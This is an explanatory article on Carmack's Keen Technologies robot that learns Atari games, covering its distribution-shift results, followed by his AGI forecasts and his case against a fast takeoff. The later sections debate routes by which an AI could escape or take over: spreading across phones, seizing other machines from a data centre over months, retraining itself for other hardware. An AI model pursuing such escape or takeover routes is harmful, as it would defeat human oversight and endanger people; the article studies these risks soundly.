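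V comes from a second copy of the network, the target network, which the software refreshes every 32 frames, or about once a second. Without this copy, every adjustment to the network would also change its training target.

The agent also keeps a replay buffer, a store of past experience. On every fourth frame, it trains on 16 samples from the buffer: the four newest and 12 picked at random. The random samples keep the network from training only on the latest frames, which are nearly identical. According to Carmack's notes, his Keen colleagues Sutton and Modayil liked the idea of learning from the stream of experience without a replay buffer, but he doubted that an agent could learn varied tasks over several days that way.

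One action in 64 is random, or about one every four seconds. The agent needs some random actions to discover moves it has underrated. But Carmack noted that even a small share of random actions severely limits the score in many games, where the agent can lose a life with one push in the wrong direction.

These techniques are all older than Keen. Javed and colleagues chose them to test whether existing algorithms could learn on the robot, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Keen has found any of the missing ideas Carmack was looking for.

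### Six games in 145 hours

Carmack's warning about mechanical parts was right. Screws came loose, the plastic gears in the servo motors wore out and a plastic connector broke. Once Keen had fixed these, the Atari joystick began to wear out because the robot jerked it more violently than people do. Keen made the movements smoother, but the new settings sometimes caused a motor to draw so much current that someone had to restart it by hand. Keen's last fix was a "reflex": if the current exceeds 1.2 amps, the software commands the motor to stay where it is and cuts its torque for a thousandth of a second.

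After that, the robots ran for weeks. The parts bought for one robot cost about $400, and Javed and colleagues put the cost of the whole system at under $1,000.

In the main experiment, each agent began with no knowledge and learned a single game for about five and a half hours. Keen repeated this at least four times for each of six games. The runs totaled nearly 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. Each agent had about 1.2 million frames to learn from, less than a hundredth of the usual 200 million.

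The agents improved at all six games. The table gives the lowest and highest values on the scale of each chart that Javed and colleagues published, converted from rewards per frame to rewards per minute. The results fall within these limits, but the table doesn't show the exact figure for any run.

| Game | Average since the start, during learning | Trained agents, tested on both robots |
|---|---|---|
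| Assault | 0 to 29 | 20 to 32 |
| Asterix | 5 to 34 | 11 to 43 |
| Kangaroo | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 44 to 114 | 65 to 125 |
| Pong | −27 to −4 | −23 to 11 |
| Seaquest | 2 to 26 | 7 to 39 |

The averages in the middle column include the first hours, when the agents played clumsily, so they understate how well the agents played by the end. The clearest example is Pong, where the average never got above zero, which would mean losing more points than it won. Yet the scale for the trained agents reaches 11 a minute, so at least one of them was apparently beating the computer opponent.

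These results are hard to judge. The tags show +1 for every gain, whether it is a dot worth 10 points in Ms. Pac-Man or a bonus worth thousands, so nobody can convert the rewards into game scores and compare them with published results. Javed and colleagues also did not test human players on the same set-up. In 2025 Keen Technologies had described human-level performance as feasible, but the paper does not show whether it is.

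### The same game on a different robot

The more interesting experiment tested the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it is used. Keen trained agents on one robot for six hours, stopped the learning, and tested them on that robot and on a second one of the same design with its own joystick. The agents did worse on the second robot in all six games.

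The loss was largest in games that depend on exact timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The charts give only rough limits on the size of the loss. If their scales cover all the results, the agents lost at most a little over a third of their reward rate in Assault and about half in Ms. Pac-Man. The scales for the other four games are too wide to give a useful limit.

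Keen then let agents keep learning for another six hours after the switch, in Pong and Kangaroo, and their performance on the new robot improved. This result is based on three runs of one game and two of the other, and Javed and colleagues do not say how much of the lost performance the agents recovered. They also plotted a one-hour moving average, which would hide a recovery that took only a few minutes.

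This result is the best evidence Keen has published for continual learning. Nobody programmed the difference between the two robots or would have thought to put it in a simulator. The result also partly answers Carmack's question about what else reality would add. However, the test involved very few robots, so the usual size of the drop could be quite different. Keen also changed the robot and the joystick together, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the drop.

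A bigger gap is that learning on the job is only one way to deal with such differences. Engineers can also vary the conditions during training so the agent doesn't learn to depend on one exact delay. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an undated independent project, did this for Pong. It measured about 1,100 times how long a Stretch 3 robot needed to move an arcade stick, typically around 300 milliseconds, and built a simulator with random delays drawn from those measurements. On the real robot, agents trained with a constant delay did poorly, while the agent trained with random delays won, partly by finding a spot where it hardly had to move.

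That agent needed about 500 million steps of simulated practice, over 800 times as many as Keen's agents took on their robots. But simulated steps are easier to collect, and the two projects used different robots and algorithms, so the ratio does not show which approach is better. Javed and colleagues suggest experiments that might, such as testing agents with hundreds of millions of frames of simulated training on Keen's robot, and comparing agents that learn from a few hours of human play with those that learn only from their own experience. Until someone runs these experiments, the result shows that a fixed policy can be fragile, but not that learning on the individual robot is the best solution.

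### Other tests of the same problem

Researchers have also begun to test, without robots, how well general-purpose models perform in real time. *AutoPILOT* (2026) has models play the same games twice, once with the game paused while the model thinks and once without pauses, and uses the difference to measure how much slowness hurts performance. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) keeps the previous command active until the model's next one arrives, and records how old each action is when it takes effect. It identifies the conflict between careful reasoning and fast response as a central practical problem.

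These tests support Carmack's complaint about turn-based benchmarks and suggest that much of the real-time problem can be studied in software. But they test something different from Keen's experiment. *AtariBench* gives a general-purpose model, which already has what it learned in training, 30 seconds of play per run, while Keen's agent starts untrained and has hours to learn. Carmack admitted he was a little wary that language models might eventually take over this area too. He wrote that if a language model could carefully learn to do well in an environment absent from its training data, that would be an important lesson "even if grotesquely inefficient".

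Javed and colleagues believe theirs is the first robotic platform that is both affordable and durable. They don't claim to be the first to train a robot directly, and cite work from 2023 in which a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. Other groups also want cheaper hardware. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran Venkatapathy, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source platform for robots that learn by competing against each other.

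Keen has released its code and building instructions, and Javed and colleagues published the work in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. There is little evidence that anyone else has used the robot. The published version thanks Praneet Kedari and Adam Patni, who are not among the authors, for finding a weak spot in a part "that repeatedly broke". This is slightly at odds with the claim of weeks without mechanical failure, although the long runs may have come after the repair.

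The experiment also doesn't address learning several games in sequence, a problem that took up much of Carmack's talk. Keen trained a new agent for each game, whereas Carmack wants one agent that can learn a game, spend millions of steps on others and still play the first one well. Current agents play almost at random when they return to an old game, though they relearn it faster than they first learned it. They also start each new game as if they had never played one.

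Carmack proposed a benchmark for this. One agent would go through perhaps eight games three times, playing each game for 400,000 frames per round, and only the scores in the last round would count. Nobody would tell the agent which game it was playing. To pass, it would at least have to beat BBF, one of the fastest-learning Atari programs, starting from scratch. With eight games, the test would take 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours at the console's normal speed. Keen's robots have run for longer than that, but Keen has yet to publish a result on such a test.

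## Carmack's AGI forecasts and views on AI risk

Keen's published agents each play a single Atari game. Carmack has forecast that around 2030 there will be a system more like a young child, which most people would accept as an intelligent being. His view that AI safety can wait depends on how he expects such a system to arrive and what he expects to happen afterward.

### The forecasts

| Date | Estimate | What it refers to |
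|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 50% by 2030 | Signs of life, from anyone |
| August 2022 | 55–60% by 2030 | The same |
| Early 2023 | About 60% by 2030, 95% by 2050 | The same |
| September 2023 | A goal for 2030, with no probability | A prototype built by Keen |

The date of the earliest estimate is approximate because Carmack was recalling it from memory. He told Lex Fridman's podcast that it was from "a couple years ago", but told Dallas Innovates that it was from three or four years back. He also uses the numbers loosely, as earlier in the Fridman interview he had still put the chance at 50%.

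Carmack's probabilities are for anyone in the world achieving AGI, while the goal announced through Amii in September 2023 was Keen's own. He had put his own chance of solving AGI at a couple of percent, so he can be fairly confident that someone will succeed by 2030 and still expect Keen to miss its target.

The rise in Carmack's estimate from 50% to 60% is bigger than it looks, because less time was left before 2030. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a 50% chance over the eleven years from 2020 to 2030 is about 6% a year, and by early 2023, with eight years left, the total should have fallen to about 40%. A 60% chance over eight years requires about 11% a year. Carmack attributed the increase to "a little sense of acceleration" in the field. His 95% for 2050 implies about 10% a year after 2030, close to the rate before it.

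Part of his case was that other people's forecasts had been getting shorter. Ten years earlier, he said, a typical expert would have guessed 50 to 70 years, and some would have said centuries or never. He also thinks experts tend to be too pessimistic because they picture all the problems they couldn't solve alone and forget the thousands of other people working on them. These are reasons to distrust a very long forecast, but they do little to support 2030 over 2040.

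Several news outlets reported a much stronger claim. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) refers to finished AGI in its headline instead of a prototype, although the article quotes Sutton's more modest statement that "at least we can make a contribution". TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* made the same mistake, and TechSpot wrote that Carmack believed AGI would be shown off around 2030. Both articles quote his actual prediction that "something really big and important" would be publicly visible in six, seven or eight years (2029 to 2031), which isn't a promise of AGI.

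Business Insider reported more accurately that Carmack expected AGI by the 2030s. He had told Dallas Innovates that AGI was essentially inevitable and very likely in that decade. Taken literally, this conflicts with a 60% chance by 2030, which leaves at most 40% for later. He may have meant that the first signs would come around 2030 and a more complete system some years later.

### What counts as signs of life

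On the podcast, Carmack gave the example of a toddler with a learning disability who can still enjoy a favourite TV show and video game and learns in a recognisably human way. He told Dallas Innovates that the system would be no Einstein and might not even be able to multiply.

He sets the threshold this low because he thinks the rest would be engineering. Developers could save a copy of the artificial child, try a lesson, and restore the copy if the lesson failed. They could also teach two copies in different ways and compare the results. Carmack thought AGI would be "a done deal" once large numbers of engineers and developmental psychologists could work like this.

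Carmack's standard is high in other ways. He said that the impressive systems of 2022 were not close to being a "being", because they just took an input and returned an output. He described the brain as a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, that keeps producing actions. A being in his sense learns all its life, has long-term memory and interests, and isn't built for any particular task. The systems that played Atari in 2022 were trained to maximize a reward that people had written by hand for each game, and none would choose to play because it was the most interesting thing to do. Carmack suspected that the "master reward", whatever makes a system curious and leads it to set goals, might be one of the half-dozen missing ideas.

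Consciousness is a more awkward part of the test. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that most people would recognise the system as "intelligent and conscious". On the podcast, however, he said that consciousness is roughly how a brain feels when it is running, and that subjective experience isn't essential to intelligence. He added that he didn't care about philosophical arguments over whether a machine only seems to have it. He was therefore probably describing how people would see the system. Public opinion is an unreliable measure, since Carmack expected some people never to be convinced and observed that many already see humanity in toys.

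This makes the forecast hard to score. Carmack likes to bet on his predictions. He has bet $10,000 that nobody will have set foot on Mars by 2030, and another $10,000 that robotaxis will be as common in major cities by then as Ubers were in 2022. When he proposed the Mars bet to a room of confident engineers, they began to think about launch windows and delays, and several wanted easier terms. A bet on when AGI will show signs of life would need even more negotiation.

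### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Leading AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, hold conversations, and switch between subjects without a separate program for each. Carmack's toddler test does not require even multiplication, so these systems would have passed it if it measured only ability.

Language models do worst on lifelong learning, which was already Carmack's objection to them. A model can keep notes, and its developer can train a new version, but the individual system doesn't develop as a child does. It also mostly works on what people ask instead of following interests of its own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also named continual learning as one of the breakthroughs still missing. In its summary of Carmack's 2025 talk, Amii describes him as still working on "fundamental, unsolved" problems.

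Signs of life have probably not appeared by Carmack's standard, though this is uncertain, mainly because his wording leaves room for argument. Someone could reasonably say that good notes and frequent retraining amount to lifelong learning, or that many users already treat these systems as intelligent beings.

The early-2023 figures are his latest known probabilities. If nothing so far has fulfilled his forecast, the rate of 11% a year gives about a 37% chance for the four years from 2027 to 2030. Carmack himself might well give a higher figure after the progress of the past few years. The outcome by the end of 2030 will not show whether 60% was a good estimate, since someone who gives 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten.

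Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, gave a wider range for a much more demanding target. In August 2025, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem* that they were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That range runs from before the date Carmack gives for toddler-level AI to the mid-2040s. Carmack and MIRI disagree more about what will happen after such AI is built than about when it will be built.

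### The case against a fast takeoff

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not believe in a fast takeoff, for engineering reasons. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater power within days, weeks or months.

Carmack expected the first human-level system to need thousands of GPUs, and said that renting even a thousand at once had recently been hard. Data centres take years to build, and mistakes are slow to fix. He had heard of one where the network was wired wrongly and took a month to redo.

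This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Companies have since built data centres with more than 100,000 GPUs to train and run language models, so whoever finds the missing ideas may not have to wait for one to be built. Carmack guessed that the hardware needed for one human-level system might run a "clan" of 128 at once. If a clan needed 5,000 GPUs, a site with 100,000 could run 20 clans, or 2,560 systems.

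Carmack hasn't answered this point, but his other remarks suggest he would say that 2,560 toddlers are no threat. They would still need an upbringing, and he wants people to teach them in real time. That argument seems incomplete to me, since he also imagined the members of a clan learning in parallel. If they could pool what they learned, 128 of them would gather 128 years of experience in one year.

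Carmack was most dismissive of the idea that an AI could escape onto the internet and take over the world in an instant. He said a computer can open network connections only so fast, however clever its software. Fridman suggested that an AI might instead spread across billions of phones and household devices. Carmack replied that a million phones might match the raw computing power of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse, but they would have to exchange data over mobile connections and might run at a thousandth of the speed. At that speed, the phones would take 2.7 years to do what the GPUs could do in a day.

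Carmack's argument is strong against a single mind spread across the world's phones. But an AI could stay in its data centre and gradually take control of other machines from there. A computer that opened only ten connections a second would still make about 155 million in 180 days. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. It is unclear whether Amodei meant that a takeover could be that close or that it would take that long to carry out, but a limit on connections per second offers little protection either way. Carmack's best answer would probably be that a takeover lasting months gives people time to notice it and shut the AI down, though this helps only if they do notice.

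Carmack also argued that an AGI could not simply move elsewhere, because its developers would have built it around a particular chip and way of connecting chips. Critics reply that instead of copying itself, it could write or train a different system to suit other hardware. Carmack's belief that an AGI's program would be short makes this easier to imagine, because there would be little code to adapt. But he noted that a copy of the code would be of little use without the right "life experience curriculum".

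So far, AI has gained expert skills before it could learn like a child. Language models can already program, and if someone adds continual learning to one, the first system to pass Carmack's test may be an expert programmer from the start. Carmack could also argue that a toddler can't write AI software, and that people would have studied toddler-level systems for years before one could, but this assumes that childlike learning comes before expert skill.

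These practical points rest on an expectation of smooth progress. Carmack thinks animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than people like to admit, and he expects machines that behave like animals before any that match people. Critics find this hard to reconcile with his belief that fewer than six insights are missing. If each is essential, a system with all but one might do very little, and adding the last could suddenly make it far more capable. Carmack might answer that each insight should produce something useful by itself, perhaps an artificial mouse and then a cat. He said in early 2023 that nobody had built either.

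Bensinger and colleagues argue that progress won't pause at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A distinction Carmack drew in 2022 partly answers this. He accepted that machines become superhuman at anything people can define and score precisely, as they can in Go, but thought murkier work, such as contributing to a strategy meeting, was different. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program's speed or error rate is easy to score, but the choice of what to investigate isn't.

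### Whether safety work can wait

Carmack called safety work "premature" on the podcast and said he would not put any of his money into it. He thinks people should start talking seriously about safety and ethics once the artificial toddler exists, and probably not before. Because he expects no fast takeoff, he thinks there will be time for these debates "when we know the shape of what we're debating". Someone could reject a fast takeoff and still want safety research now, however, because a slow danger may also take a long time to prepare for.

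Carmack himself raised the main objection, that the work may have to start early because societies are slow to reach agreement or even to come up with ideas. Some people think this, he said, and "maybe that's true". His own timetable gives the objection some force. In early 2023 he imagined businesses hiring artificial workers by the dozen in ten years, only about three years after his date for signs of life. He offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, but three years is not long to agree on rules and put them into practice, especially while many engineers are rushing to improve the system.

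The missing "master reward" is another difficulty, because Carmack assumed that people would control the reward signals but thought nobody knew what the most important one should be. Whoever builds the toddler will therefore already have made a choice about its goals. Carmack knows this hazard from ordinary programming. Recalling his first computers, he said that a machine that does exactly what you tell it has a touch of the monkey's paw, the charm in the horror story that grants wishes in ways their owner regrets. Bensinger and colleagues think a superhuman AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. If they are right, researchers should study the problem before someone settles on the reward.

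Signs of life may also be the wrong warning to watch for. Carmack chose a childlike learner because he expected AGI to begin as one, but a system can be dangerous without learning throughout its life or preferring some video games to others. The people now most worried about AI mostly fear successors to language models. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

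Bensinger and colleagues also cite a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, who gave Carmack his reading list. Such views of the risk are judgements by well-informed people, not measurements, and they vary a lot. Hinton has suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

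Carmack could answer that his principle was to wait until it was clear what was being debated, and that with language models it now is. He could then support safety work on today's systems without giving up what he said in 2022. He has not said this, and his published remarks on the subject are old enough that he may have changed his mind.

When Dallas Innovates asked what would follow from AGI, Carmack talked about the economy, not danger. He compared adding artificial workers to immigration and population growth, and said the world was hugely better with 8 billion people than it had been with 50 million living in caves. But in the April 2025 remarks that Willison quotes, he called it an open question whether AI would leave more or fewer game developers. He said game development could become like farming, where machines let a tiny workforce supply everyone, or more like social media, where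 people make a living at many different scales.

Carmack did mention some risks that come from people. He thought users becoming emotionally invested in early, limited AI systems might be more dangerous than users being cruel to them. He also raised the risk of someone stealing an AGI program, which he compared to a spy film. Franzen, who worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other, would presumably see that theft as the more serious problem.
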